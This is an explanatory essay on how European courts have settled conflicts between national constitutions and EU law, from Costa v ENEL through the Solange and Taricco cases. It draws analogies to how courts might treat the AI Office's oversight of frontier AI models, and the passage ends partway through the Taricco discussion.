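# Settling conflicts between national, regional and international AI law

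## The layers of AI law and the question of who decides last

A company that builds or sells AI systems in Europe is subject to several legal orders. National courts apply national constitutions. The European Union makes laws that bind its 27 member states and the people and companies in them. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, drafts human rights treaties. Governments and researchers have also proposed a worldwide body for the most capable AI models. The rules from these sources are usually compatible or cover different matters. European courts have disagreed for about sixty years over who decides which rule a company must follow when they conflict. Very little of this disagreement has concerned AI. The leading cases arose from electricity bills, customs duties, bond purchases and terrorism sanctions, so any lessons they hold for AI are by analogy.

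### Four layers, one rule from each

At the national level, the German Constitutional Court reviews public acts against the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. In 2023, it found statutes in the states of Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they gave police overly broad powers to use software for automated analysis of pooled data.

Among other things, the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, obliges the states that ratify it to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights. At the global level there are only proposals. One common proposal is for an agency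 modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the largest training runs of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

These rules take legal effect in different ways. A judge in any member state can apply an EU regulation directly. A Council of Europe treaty binds the state, but its effect inside the country depends on that country's constitutional rules on treaties. A global AI agency would presumably start from the same weaker position.

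### Conflicts over power, rights and risk

Layers of law can conflict over who has the power to act at all. Suppose the AI Office orders a developer to withdraw a model that a member state's intelligence service relies on. The government might accept the safety analysis and still object that national security lies outside the Union's powers. If a national court examines that objection, it carries out ultra vires review, checking whether an EU body has exceeded the powers the treaties gave it.

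In a clash over rights, by contrast, nobody disputes the EU's power to act. Suppose the Commission demands a developer's internal safety records, and a national court reads its constitution's protection against self-incrimination more broadly than EU law does. Both legal orders protect the same right, but the national constitution gives the developer more protection.

Other clashes are over technical judgments of risk. The AI Office's evaluators might conclude that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, while a national institute runs its own tests and concludes that it does not. A court can decide whose tests count and how closely judges should examine them, but it can't find the answer to the technical question in a constitution.

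Actual disputes will mix the three, and the parties have a reason to recast one kind as another. A government that has lost an argument about risk can restate it as an argument about power, the kind constitutional courts are used to hearing.

As of December 2026, no national constitutional court is known to have rejected an obligation under the AI Act, and no conflict of these kinds between the layers of AI law is known to have reached one. The German police ruling comes closest on rights, but the court was testing German statutes against the German constitution, and no EU rule prevented it from doing so.

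### Primacy and an unpaid electricity bill

The EU's own answer to who decides last is primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Italy nationalised its electricity industry through a law of 6 December 1962, which transferred the assets of private suppliers to a new public body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who held shares in one of those suppliers, refused to pay an invoice. The Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, put the sum at 1,925 lire. Costa argued that the nationalisation breached the 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, and persuaded the small-claims judge to ask the Court what the treaty meant.

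The Italian government called the request "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had only to apply an Italian statute. Italy's Constitutional Court had taken a similar position early in 1964. It reasoned that the treaty had entered Italian law through a 1957 statute, so the later nationalisation law prevailed.

In *Costa v ENEL* the Court of Justice (1964) rejected this. It held that the member states had created a community of unlimited duration, with its own institutions and real powers, and had so limited their sovereign rights. Because they had done this reciprocally, none of them could later give precedence to its own measures. Domestic provisions, "however framed", could not override treaty law without depriving it of its character as Community law. The European Parliament's *Costa v Enel judgment* (2024) also highlights a practical argument that if national law could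 prevail, any state could escape a treaty rule it disliked by passing a statute, and the law would soon differ from country to country.

Costa gained little from the ruling. Two of the four treaty articles he had cited gave individuals no rights they could use in court. The other two, on freedom of establishment and state monopolies, did give such rights, but the judges left it to the Milan court to decide whether Italy had broken the monopoly rule.

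Primacy is also narrower than it sounds, because national judges set aside the conflicting rule only in the case at hand, and the Court of Justice does not strike down national statutes. The treaties themselves do not state the principle. The proposed European constitution would have done so, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, and the governments settled for a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007. The Court has nonetheless held since 1970 that primacy extends to national constitutions, which many constitutional courts have never fully accepted.

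### How a question travels to Luxembourg and back

The judge in *Costa* used a procedure called the preliminary reference. *Precedence of European law*, an entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, defines the result as a reply to a national court's question about the interpretation or validity of EU law.

A preliminary reference starts with a national lawsuit whose outcome depends on a point of EU law. The national judge may suspend the case and send a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so, unless the point cannot affect the result or the answer is already clear. In Costa v ENEL, the Milan judge made the order on 16 January 1964, and the papers reached the Court on 20 February. The parties, the Commission and interested governments then submit written observations, as Costa, ENEL, Italy and the Commission did that May.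 An Advocate General may add an opinion before the Court answers. The Court gave its answer in Costa on 15 July. It may extract a proper question from a badly drafted one, but it does not investigate the facts or apply the treaty to the dispute. The case then returns to the national judge, who decides it in line with the Court's answer.

Two courts thus share one case, which begins and ends in the national court. Only that court can refer the question; the parties cannot. A judge can therefore avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking. Mac Amhlaigh (2011), in *Questioning Constitutional Pluralism*, observes that courts that rejected primacy mostly avoided the question in the 1960s and 1970s, either by making no references or by finding that EU law did not apply. Courts that do refer can also use the question to argue for a particular answer. Lawyers call the resulting exchange of references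 and reasoned judgments "judicial dialogue".

### Only Luxembourg may invalidate an EU act

*Costa* concerned a national law that might breach EU law, but sometimes a national judge suspects that the EU act is the unlawful one. This happened in *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987), a dispute over East German binoculars. A West German importer had bought them through firms in Denmark and the United Kingdom and claimed exemption from duty under a protocol on trade between the two Germanies. Customs officials first accepted the claim and then rejected it, but they were willing to waive the duty because the importer had acted in good faith. The amount was too large for them to waive themselves, so the decision fell to the Commission, which required payment of DM 64,346.53. A finance court in Hamburg thought the importer was right and asked the Court of Justice whether it could review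 the Commission's decision itself.

The text of the treaty gave some support to the idea that lower national courts could rule on validity themselves. It treated questions of validity and interpretation alike, and it provided that lower courts "may" refer them, which seems to imply that they may also answer them. An earlier treaty, on coal and steel, had expressly reserved validity to the Court of Justice, and the drafters of 1957 knew of that model but did not copy it. The Advocate General found at least ten published national decisions that accepted such a power or acted on it, seven of them without reservation. He recommended against it with "no little apprehension" about how such a ruling would be received.

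The Court of Justice (1987) ruled that national courts may consider whether an EU act is valid, but that only the Court itself may declare one invalid, because only it can keep the law uniform across the member states. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer delivered on 30 June 2005*, another Advocate General, Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer (2005), acknowledged that the resulting duty to refer is "purely a product of case-law". A national court that doubts the Court of Justice's authority can therefore point out that the Court itself made the rule giving it the last word on EU acts.

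Despite this rule, national courts may provisionally suspend the effect of an EU regulation (Court of Justice, 1995). The judge must have serious doubts about the regulation's validity, refer the question to the Court of Justice, find a threat of serious and irreparable damage, weigh the Community's interest and respect what the EU courts have already decided. Applied to AI, this would let a court in Hamburg or Milan suspend a national measure based on a doubtful EU rule about frontier models, but not annul the EU rule itself.

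### The national identity clause

The EU treaties give national constitutions some recognition. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect its member states' national identities, "inherent in their fundamental structures, political and constitutional". Under the same article, national security remains the sole responsibility of each state. An earlier version of the identity clause appeared in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, when many people feared a European superstate.

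The Court of Justice has mostly applied the clause to small matters. It let Austria, as a republic, remove a noble title from a woman's entry in the civil register, and it let Lithuania insist on Lithuanian spelling in official documents. It rejected a Belgian language rule as disproportionate. In each case the Court treated national identity as one interest among others and weighed them itself.

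Several constitutional courts disagree and hold that certain core principles of their constitutions stand above any outside rule, and that only they can say what those principles are. Germany's court calls this doctrine constitutional identity, and Italy's calls it counter-limits. Both sides can therefore cite Article 4(2) and still disagree about who interprets it. The governments of Poland and Hungary have also invoked it to justify disobeying EU law, which has strengthened the charge that such doctrines help autocrats.

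For frontier AI, the sentence on national security may matter more than the one on identity. The same model can be both a consumer product and an intelligence tool, and a state that wants to avoid oversight by the AI Office will probably describe it as an intelligence tool.

### Constitutional pluralism

In 1993 the German Constitutional Court approved the Maastricht Treaty but held that the German constitution would prevail in a conflict with EU law. Both it and the European Court of Justice now openly claimed final authority. Constitutional pluralism is the view that both claims are genuine, that neither is simply superior, and that the courts should manage conflicts by accommodating each other.

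The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick founded constitutional pluralism. Loughlin (2014) sets out his argument in *Constitutional pluralism* before attacking it. MacCormick defined law as any order of norms that institutions make and apply, so more than one legal order can exist in the same place. Such an order has a constitution once it has a self-sufficient set of norms that empower its institutions, and its judges must look within it for the source of their authority. MacCormick compared a state with an international church. Each may accept that the other's constitution is valid, but neither has a compelling reason to regard the other as the source of its own validity. He thought the EU and its member states stood in the same relation. On this view, the EU court in Luxembourg and the German constitutional court in Karlsruhe see a conflict differently, and there is no third position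 from which to correct either of them.

MacCormick changed his mind about how to settle conflicts between EU and national law. At first he held that the law gives no answer in such cases and political judgment has to settle them, a position he came to call radical pluralism. In later work he placed both legal orders under international law, which could supply rules for the conflict. The difference matters for any global AI body. If the later view is right, a treaty on frontier models would naturally rank above both EU law and the national constitutions. On the earlier view, it would only add another competing claim to final authority.

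Miguel Poiares Maduro, a former Advocate General at the Court of Justice, asked how courts should behave if they have to live with rival claims. He compared their task to counterpoint in music, in which separate melodies harmonise without merging. Mac Amhlaigh lists Maduro's principles. Courts should respect one another's identity and accept that none ranks above the rest. They should aim at a coherent European legal order, listen to the courts of other member states as well as to Luxembourg, and justify each decision in universal terms. They should also compare institutions before deciding which one should settle a question, although Mac Amhlaigh finds this last principle vague. The demand for universal reasons constrains courts, because a court that excused its country's leading AI developer from an EU safety duty would have to offer a ground on which every other national court could excuse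 its own.

Poiares Maduro, in *Three Claims of Constitutional Pluralism*, goes further and argues that the question of final authority *ought* to stay open. EU law makes national democracies take into account people who are affected by their decisions but have no vote there. It lets states jointly regain some control over cross-border processes that none of them can control alone. It also checks national politics when a narrow interest has captured it. National constitutions guard against abuse of power by the Union. Each legal order corrects faults in the other, and permanently ranking one above the other would end that. His point about cross-border processes fits frontier AI fairly well, since a model trained in one country is soon used in many others.

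Mattias Kumm offered something closer to a test. In Mac Amhlaigh's account, a national judge should begin with a presumption in favour of applying EU law uniformly and effectively. Three things can rebut it:

- EU law threatens a fundamental right and, in the national court's view, does not protect that right adequately.
- The EU institutions have exceeded their powers, and the safeguards against their doing so are insufficient.
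- The EU rule violates a specific national constitutional commitment to democracy, such as the right of an elected parliament to make policy.

Kumm wanted legal criteria because judges who decide such cases on political grounds endanger their own legitimacy, and cannot enforce their decisions without political support anyway. His criteria fit conflicts over rights and power well, but they don't cover disagreements about risk. If a national court merely thinks that the AI Office has misjudged how dangerous a model is, the presumption stands and EU law applies. Kumm was not writing about AI, but the result seems sensible because constitutional judges have no special skill in reading model evaluations.

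### Loughlin's objection and the replies

Martin Loughlin, a public lawyer at the London School of Economics, thinks the idea is an oxymoron. He distinguishes power, the ability to compel obedience, from authority, the right to it. Power can be divided among many bodies, but sovereignty, in the legal sense, is ultimate authority, and two bodies cannot both hold it over the same people. Loughlin argues that institutions and empowering rules are not enough to make the EU's legal order a constitution, since by that standard a Mafia organisation would have one too. In his view, authority is political because the people subject to it believe in its right to rule, and in Europe that belief still attaches to the member states.

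He then argues that pluralists face a dilemma. They can leave the question of final authority open, but then they are describing a stand-off and have no basis for telling anyone how to act. Or they can resolve it with a higher set of principles, as MacCormick did with international law, but that creates a single hierarchy, so they are no longer pluralists.

Loughlin criticises Poiares Maduro's earlier chapter at length, but Poiares Maduro had already answered much the same charge from other critics in that chapter. He answers the second horn by arguing that his principles come from no higher authority. A court proposes a rule by deciding a case in a certain way, and the proposal becomes a rule if other courts adopt it. He disputes the underlying premise by arguing that constitutions have always divided power and left "who decides who decides" partly unsettled, as the separation of powers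 does inside a single state. He thinks it is circular to insist on one closed source of authority when the legal orders are already entangled.

That reply is sound but limited. Loughlin has a strong case against pluralism as a theory of sovereignty, but his case is much weaker against pluralism as advice for judges, who can practise restraint without first agreeing on the nature of the state. Pluralism has more trouble with a question from another critic, Alexander Somek, who asks what happens when a conflict cannot be prevented or solved. Poiares Maduro answers that one purpose of pluralism is to legitimate leaving this question open, and that techniques of accommodation make such conflicts rarer. That may be enough for a treaty ratification, but a developer under one order to release its safety records and another to withhold them needs an answer by a set date.

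Mac Amhlaigh would instead drop pluralism in relations between the EU and its states and treat a national court's refusal as civil disobedience by an institution. The court breaks the law of a system whose authority it otherwise accepts, and every constitutional order has to tolerate some disobedience of this kind. Under this approach, the developer would at least know which rule is the law in the meantime.

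In 2017 the evidence seemed to show that courts do accommodate one another. Bobić (2017), in *The Jurisprudence of Constitutional Conflict in the European Union*, compared the Court of Justice with the constitutional courts of most member states and found that all of them used a vocabulary of mutual respect and self-restraint. Pierdominici (2017), in *The Theory of EU Constitutional Pluralism*, defended the theory against newer critics who thought the euro crisis had made it unsustainable. He cited the German Constitutional Court's first preliminary reference, made in 2014, on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The German court had threatened to disobey, but it accepted the Court of Justice's answer, with complaints. A second German reference on bond purchases was then on its way, and Pierdominici thought it easy to predict that the Court of Justice would take those complaints into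 account. In 2020 the German court refused to follow the Court of Justice's answer to that second reference.

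## Solange: a national court defers on condition

Conditional deference means that a court declines to review another legal order's acts as long as that order gives comparable protection. The German Constitutional Court developed the idea over 26 years, in disputes about maize, mushrooms and bananas. French courts and the European Court of Human Rights have since adopted versions of it, as Lang, Kovács and Kumm (2025) note in *Re-Examining Solange I*.

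### The forfeited deposit

In August 1967 Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, a grain trader in Frankfurt, obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of the year. Community rules required a deposit, which the company would lose if it exported less. In October the German finance ministry reimposed a levy that made further exports unprofitable. The company shipped about 11,487 tonnes, and a German agency kept DM 17,026.47 of the deposit. The company sued in the Frankfurt Administrative Court, arguing that the scheme restricted its freedom of occupation under the Basic Law more than necessary.

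Lang (2025) explains the deposit's purpose in *Solange I in the Mirror of Time*, a study based partly on archive files. The Community kept grain prices above world levels, and the Commission needed reliable trade figures to do this. Licences could supply them only if traders lost money by leaving a licence unused. The Frankfurt judges thought traders could simply report the exports they had not made, and saw the loss of the deposit as a fine on a company that had done nothing wrong. Lang finds this overstated, since the company had taken a commercial risk in a heavily subsidised market.

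The Frankfurt court asked the Court of Justice whether the deposit rules were lawful. It mentioned the German constitution in its reasons but not in its questions. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), the Court of Justice addressed the constitutional issue anyway. It held that only Community law could determine whether a Community act was valid, so national constitutions were irrelevant. But it also promised to protect fundamental rights itself, as "an integral part of the general principles of law", drawing on the constitutional traditions the member states shared. It then upheld the deposit rules.

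Lang points out that this promise was not very reassuring. The judges did not identify which rights were at stake or weigh the harm to the company. They also stressed that applying for a licence was voluntary, though nobody could export without one.

### Five votes to three

The Frankfurt judges did not accept the answer, and in November 1971 they referred the dispute to the German Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The court ruled in its *Order of 29 May 1974*, known as *Solange I*, from the German for "as long as".

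Article 24 of the Basic Law allowed Germany to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations. Five of the eight judges held that such a transfer could not alter the constitution's basic structure, including its catalogue of rights. The Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no written catalogue of rights. As long as no parliament had adopted a Community catalogue that matched the German one, German courts could challenge Community rules before the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

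The majority kept this power narrow. A German judge had to ask the Court of Justice first. Only the Constitutional Court could then refuse to apply the rule, and its refusal would have effect only in Germany. The majority also expected the problem to disappear after the Community's "transitional phase".

All eight judges then agreed that the deposit breached no German right, so the company lost. The court had claimed a far-reaching power in a case that did not require it. Lang thinks the courts in Luxembourg and Frankfurt had taken such incompatible positions that the judges could hardly avoid the question. Farahat and Violante (2025), in *Promoting European Constitutionalism*, add that the Constitutional Court also wanted to stay involved in rights cases, because ordinary German courts could have bypassed it by sending them to Luxembourg.

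Justices Rupp, Hirsch and Wand dissented on the power to review. They argued that Germany had agreed to recognise Community acts when it ratified the treaty, so German courts could not review them. They accepted that the Basic Law limited which powers Germany could transfer, but thought the transfer stayed within those limits because the Court of Justice already protected the same core rights through its case law. A written catalogue was, in their view, only one way to protect those rights. They also warned that review by national courts would leave Community rules applying in some member states and not in others.

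The dissenters dismissed the majority's distinction between an invalid rule and an inapplicable one as "merely a difference in wording". Lang replies that a rule set aside in Germany still applies everywhere else, so the German court makes no claim about other countries. He is right about the legal effect, but the dissenters feared a common market in which a rule binds French traders and not German ones.

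The Commission considered an infringement procedure, the legal action it can take against a member state that breaks EU law. It closed the matter in November 1975 with a letter expressing confidence that the danger would never arise, according to Mayer's *A Parallel Legal Universe* (2025).

### Mushrooms and bananas

In 1976 the German authorities, citing European Community restrictions, refused a company permission to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. In 1982 the Court of Justice found nothing wrong with the restrictions. The importer complained that the Court had ignored its arguments, and wanted the German courts to refer the case either back to the Court of Justice or to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

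The German Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in its *Solange II* decision (1986). It said it would no longer review Community legislation against German fundamental rights as long as the Community, and the Court of Justice in particular, generally ensured "substantially similar" protection. Since 1974 the court had been ready to review Community rules until the Community met its condition, but now it would do so only if the Community stopped meeting it.

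Over those twelve years, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission had issued a joint declaration on fundamental rights (1977), and voters had begun electing the Parliament directly (1979). The Court of Justice had built up case law on property, economic freedom, equal treatment, religion, association and the family. It had also developed case law on proportionality, the requirement that a restriction go no further than its aim justifies.

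The Community, however, still had no binding catalogue of rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights dates from 2000 and became binding only in 2009. The German court had therefore accepted a substitute for the catalogue it had demanded, much as the dissenters had urged in 1974. The dissenters did not prevail on jurisdiction, because the court, as Mayer stresses, suspended its review in 1986 but never gave up its claim to the power of review.

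The judges also checked that the Court of Justice's members were independent and impartial, and that parties before it could be heard, defend themselves properly and choose their own counsel. They found that it met these standards, so they treated it as a court to which the Basic Law guarantees access. As a result, a German court now violates a litigant's constitutional rights if it arbitrarily refuses to make a required preliminary reference.

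*Solange II* left open what would lead the German Constitutional Court to resume reviewing Community law, a question it answered in a dispute over bananas. Germany had long imported a large quantity of bananas duty-free, but a 1993 Community regulation ended this to support growers in the Community and in certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Importers of bananas from elsewhere initially paid 100 ECU (the Community's accounting currency) a tonne within a quota and 850 above it. Nineteen companies in the Atlanta group, which had imported about 410,000 tonnes of these bananas a year, challenged the limits. They lost at the European Court of Justice in 1995, and the Frankfurt Administrative Court again referred the matter to the Constitutional Court.

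In its *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000*, the German Constitutional Court declared the reference inadmissible. Anyone bringing such a case must show in detail that European protection of fundamental rights has generally fallen below the level the court required in *Solange II* in 1986. This means comparing national and European protection much as the court did in that decision. Showing that one regulation treated one group of importers unjustly is not enough, and the court will not consider the merits of a case that lacks this comparison.

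### The rule in four parts

The table sets out the rule as it stood in 1974 and as the banana ruling left it.

| Part of the rule | 1974 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The Community has a written catalogue of rights, adopted by a parliament and equivalent to Germany's | European institutions generally give protection substantially similar to what the Basic Law unconditionally requires |
| Who judges it | The German Constitutional Court | The German Constitutional Court |
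| Evidence needed | A German court's view that a Community rule, as Luxembourg interprets it, violates a German right | A detailed comparison showing a general decline in protection |
| If the condition fails | The court reviews the rule and may declare it inapplicable in Germany | The court resumes review, with the same possible result |

Lang describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. European institutions face German review if they neglect rights, and the reward for protecting rights is that the review stops. He argues that ultra vires review and constitutional identity, which German judges rely on more today, offer no such reward. The EU Court of Justice may address the German court's concerns in one case and still face equally strict scrutiny in the next.

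The second row is the weakest part because the German court both sets the condition and decides whether the Community has met it. This lets the court change the standard when it likes. It relaxed the standard in 1986, although the rule did not require it to.

As a general test, the evidence requirement also leaves no remedy in Karlsruhe for someone whose rights the European courts fail to protect in a single case. Mayer notes that in 2015 the German court got around this by reviewing individual cases as matters of constitutional identity. Since 2019 it has also applied the EU's own fundamental rights in some cases.

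The final sanction was never used in these cases. The Community rules on maize, mushrooms and bananas all survived.

### Did the threat work?

*Solange I* cannot have started the Court of Justice's recognition of fundamental rights, though many European lawyers credit it with forcing the Court to take rights seriously. The Court had already recognised them in *Stauder* in 1969 and again in the maize case in 1970. It went further in *Nold*, a coal wholesaler's case, on 14 May 1974, fifteen days before the German ruling. Ulrich Everling, a former judge of the Court, therefore called the story of *Solange I*'s influence a legend. He added that the Court's judges answered to every member state, and that threats from one national court were more likely to backfire.

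Lang defends a subtler version, in which the Court of Justice acted because it expected the German ruling. During the proceedings Pierre Pescatore, an influential judge on the Court of Justice, tried to persuade Walter Seuffert, who presided over the German case, but recalled in 2003 that he had failed. *Nold* was also the first judgment in which the Court of Justice relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the Strasbourg court enforces. Lang suggests this may have been an attempt to answer German complaints about the missing catalogue.

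This evidence is circumstantial, and the German dissent points to another explanation for *Nold*. France had recently ratified the Convention, so every Community member was now a party to it and the Court of Justice could treat it as a shared standard. If *Nold* was meant to reassure the German court, it persuaded only the three dissenters among the eight judges. They cited it from an advance copy, and Mayer concludes from this that European rights protection was already progressing before the German court ruled. The German court later praised *Nold* in *Solange II* as the decisive step.

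The evidence from after 1974 is stronger. Lang draws on the historian Bill Davies, who traced the idea for the 1977 declaration to a conversation in which Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and Gerhard Reischl, a German Advocate General at the Court of Justice, looked for ways to satisfy the German Constitutional Court. Then in *Hauer*, decided in 1979, another German administrative court told the Court of Justice that it would take the case to the Constitutional Court next. The Court of Justice responded by examining the rights involved much more closely than before, and it cited the 1977 declaration.

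Pressure from national courts had also begun before *Solange I*. William Phelan, a political scientist, points to judgments of the Italian and German constitutional courts in 1965 and 1967 that left the question of rights open. Robert Lecourt, President of the Court of Justice at the time of the maize case, later wrote that it had made sense to take precautions against a clash with national constitutions. Avbelj (2025) notes in *Solange I Between Constitutional Mimesis and Originality* that the Italian court had already insisted on rights protection in its *Frontini* ruling of December 1973. The German decision may therefore have been only one of several sources of pressure.

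Mayer accepts that *Solange I* had political effects but does not think it led directly to the Charter, which he traces to a promise by the German government elected in 1998. He also doubts that European protection of fundamental rights does much in practice, because the Court of Justice has almost never struck down EU legislation for violating them. One exception is a 2014 ruling on data retention.

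National courts probably helped to start European rights protection, and *Solange I* probably sped it up, mainly through politics. Farahat and Violante think it is hard to say more about the ruling's effect on the Court of Justice. The German judges' personal files on the case, which might show what they knew and intended, stay closed until 2034.

### A condition for an AI regulator

An AI regulator does a different job from the court that the German court was assessing, but the same structure could still apply. A national court might agree not to re-examine the AI Office's decisions on frontier models as long as the Office met certain conditions. The history of *Solange I* suggests defining these conditions by what the regulator can do, because the particular kind of document the German court demanded in 1974 turned out to be unnecessary.

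Independence is the easiest condition to borrow, but a court would have to adapt it, because an office inside the Commission could not pass a test designed for judges. The court could instead ask who may overrule the Office's evaluators, whether that person must give written reasons, and whether the evaluators have financial ties to the companies they assess.

The *Solange* cases raised no issue like access to models, because the judges could work from documents. In a case about AI, a court could check whether evaluators tested a model before release, how long they had, whether they could test it without its safety filters, and whether they saw the developer's own results. A judge can establish these facts without deciding how dangerous the model is.

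A right of appeal would have to work quickly. The mushroom importer waited ten years from the refusal of its licence to the final ruling, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. The condition should therefore include deadlines and allow for temporary court orders. It should also extend the right of appeal to people whom a model puts at risk, because a developer has no reason to appeal against a decision that is too lenient.

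The banana ruling's requirement for evidence of a general decline would fit AI badly. Such a decline is visible in a court that decides hundreds of cases, but the AI Office will make few major decisions about a handful of developers, and one bad decision could do great harm before any pattern appeared. It would be safer to let national review resume after a single serious failure, such as the release of a model that the Office had been unable to test. That lower threshold would increase the risk of fragmentation that the dissenters warned about, since courts in 27 countries could each decide that the Office had failed. Agreeing on the conditions in advance, and requiring national courts to make a preliminary reference before they act, would reduce that risk.

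## Taricco: a conflict settled by asking the European court twice

In the *Solange* cases, the German Constitutional Court set a general condition and never had to act on it. Italy's Constitutional Court objected more narrowly, to a single EU obligation. It warned that it might block the obligation and asked the Court of Justice to reconsider. The exchange took four rulings between September 2015 and May 2018, and the Court of Justice conceded most of what the Italian judges wanted.

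### Champagne and the limitation clock

Prosecutors in Cuneo, in north-west Italy, accused Ivo Taricco and six others of running a "VAT carousel" between 2005 and 2009. Shell companies issued invoices for champagne sales that never took place, and they did not pay the value added tax shown on the invoices. A company called Planet deducted that tax anyway, which let it buy champagne below the market price. The alleged fraud came to several million euros.

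The prosecution was running out of time. Most of the defendants faced up to six years in prison, which gave the state six years to convict them. Certain procedural steps restarted that period, but a 2005 law allowed it to be extended by no more than a quarter, so the case would expire after seven and a half years (eight years and nine months for the organisers). Tax fraud investigations in Italy took so long that, according to the judge in Cuneo, defendants normally escaped punishment.

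The judge asked the Court of Justice whether the cap broke EU rules on competition, state aid, VAT exemptions or sound public finances. In *Taricco and Others*, decided on 8 September 2015, the Court relied mainly on Article 325 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the judge had not mentioned. Article 325 obliges member states to deter fraud against the EU's finances and to take the same measures against it as they take against fraud affecting their own finances. VAT fraud falls under it because a share of VAT revenue goes into the EU budget.

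Italian judges therefore had to set the cap aside if it let serious fraud go unpunished "in a significant number of cases", or if Italian law allowed more time to prosecute comparable fraud against Italy itself. On the second point, the Commission had pointed out that conspiracy to smuggle tobacco had no absolute time limit. Judges were not to wait for parliament to change the law.

The Court held that setting the cap aside would not be retroactive punishment, because the alleged acts had been crimes with the same penalties all along. It cited rulings of the European Court of Human Rights that allow a state to extend a limitation period that has not yet run out. But it also told national judges who set the cap aside to respect the defendants' fundamental rights, and the Italian court later relied heavily on that sentence.

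### Why Italian judges objected

Article 25 of the Italian constitution allows punishment only under a law already in force at the time of the act. Some member states treat limitation periods as procedure, outside this guarantee. Italy, like Spain, treats them as part of substantive criminal law, together with the definition of the crime and the penalty. The Italian Constitutional Court reasons that the need to punish fades with time and the offender acquires a right to have the offence forgotten. Parliament must therefore fix the period precisely and in advance.

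EU law contained no equivalent. Paris (2017) explains in *The Italian Constitutional Court's preliminary reference in the case Taricco* that the Court of Justice read the EU Charter's guarantee against retroactive punishment as covering offences and penalties but not limitation periods.

The "Taricco rule", as Italian lawyers called it, failed the Italian test for two reasons. It removed a time limit for acts committed years before the ruling, when nobody reading Article 325 could have guessed that it had this effect. It was also vague, because a judge trying one defendant had to decide whether a significant number of other fraudsters were escaping punishment, with no figure to define "significant".

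### Frontini and the counter-limits

Italy already had a doctrine for such conflicts. In its *Frontini* judgment of 18 December 1973, the Constitutional Court gave up the position it had taken in 1964, the year of *Costa*, that the European treaty ranked as an ordinary statute. It now based Community law on Article 11 of the constitution, which permits limitations of sovereignty in favour of international organisations. Piccirilli (2018), in *The 'Taricco Saga'*, explains the practical reason for the change, which was that the constitution reserves certain matters to acts of parliament, and Community regulations could enter those areas only with constitutional backing.

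The court added that Article 11 did not permit violations of the constitution's supreme principles or of inalienable human rights. Paolo Barile, a constitutional scholar commenting on the case, called these exceptions "counter-limits", meaning limits on how far sovereignty can be limited. The name remained in use, although by 2018 the court itself had used it only once, in a 2014 judgment that did not concern EU law.

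If a counter-limit applies, the Italian Constitutional Court declares the Italian statute ratifying the treaties unconstitutional to the extent that it gives the offending EU rule effect in Italy. It does not annul the EU rule itself. Up to *Taricco*, the court had never applied a counter-limit to an EU rule. The doctrine also remains in use domestically. The court's *Relazione annuale 2025* (annual report) notes a judgment reaffirming that even constitutional amendments may not undermine the supreme principles.

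### Three questions and a warning

Some Italian courts applied *Taricco* as instructed. Ten days after the ruling, the Milan Court of Appeal instead asked the Constitutional Court to block it. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, did the same in July 2016. Both courts were hearing VAT fraud cases that would expire under the Italian cap but could end in convictions without it.

The Constitutional Court decided on 23 November 2016 to make a preliminary reference of its own. This was only its third. Until 2008 it had held that its special position prevented it from sending questions to Luxembourg at all. In its *Order No. 24 Year 2017* (2017), it asked whether Italian judges had to set the cap aside even if:

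- there was no sufficiently precise legal basis for doing so;
- limitation periods formed part of a state's substantive criminal law and so had to be fixed by statute in advance;
- doing so would conflict with the supreme principles of the state's constitution or with inalienable rights.

In its order, the court accepted the primacy of EU law and did not dispute the Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 325. It also accepted that Italy might remain liable for failing to punish fraud, and that parliament might have to act urgently. Parliament had already lengthened the limitation periods for these offences by a third in 2011, but not for acts committed before then.

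The court kept the final decision for itself. It said that if Article 325 brought into Italy a rule that breached the legality principle, the court "would be under a duty to prevent it". Luciani, in *Intelligenti pauca. Il caso Taricco torna (catafratto) a Lussemburgo*, reads this as an open warning; the title describes the case returning to Luxembourg in armour.

In the order, the Italian judges also offered the Court of Justice two ways to avoid a clash. First, they recalled the instruction in *Taricco* to respect defendants' rights and suggested that the Court had always meant to leave the constitutional check to national authorities. That is a generous reading, since the Court had also held in that ruling that setting the cap aside would not infringe the Charter. Second, and more convincingly, they pointed out that *Taricco* had dealt only with retroactivity and had not examined whether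 the rule was precise enough, although both EU and Italian law require precision.

The Italian Constitutional Court also had to address *Melloni*, a 2013 case in which the Court of Justice had refused to let Spain add its own constitutional safeguards to the European arrest warrant. The Italian court argued that the member states had agreed a common standard for the warrant, whereas EU law had never required uniform limitation periods.

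### What the Court of Justice gave up

The Court agreed to an accelerated procedure. Its Advocate General, Yves Bot, recommended on 18 July 2017 that it keep to its 2015 position, as Agence Europe's *States must remove any statutes of limitations* reported, but the judges did not follow his recommendation.

In *Criminal proceedings against M.A.S. and M.B* (2017), decided on 5 December 2017, the European court made two concessions. National courts could not set the cap aside for offences committed before 8 September 2015, the date of *Taricco*. For later offences, a national court had to decide whether the "significant number of cases" test made the law too uncertain. If it did, the court did not have to apply the Taricco rule, even though this left a breach of EU law in place.

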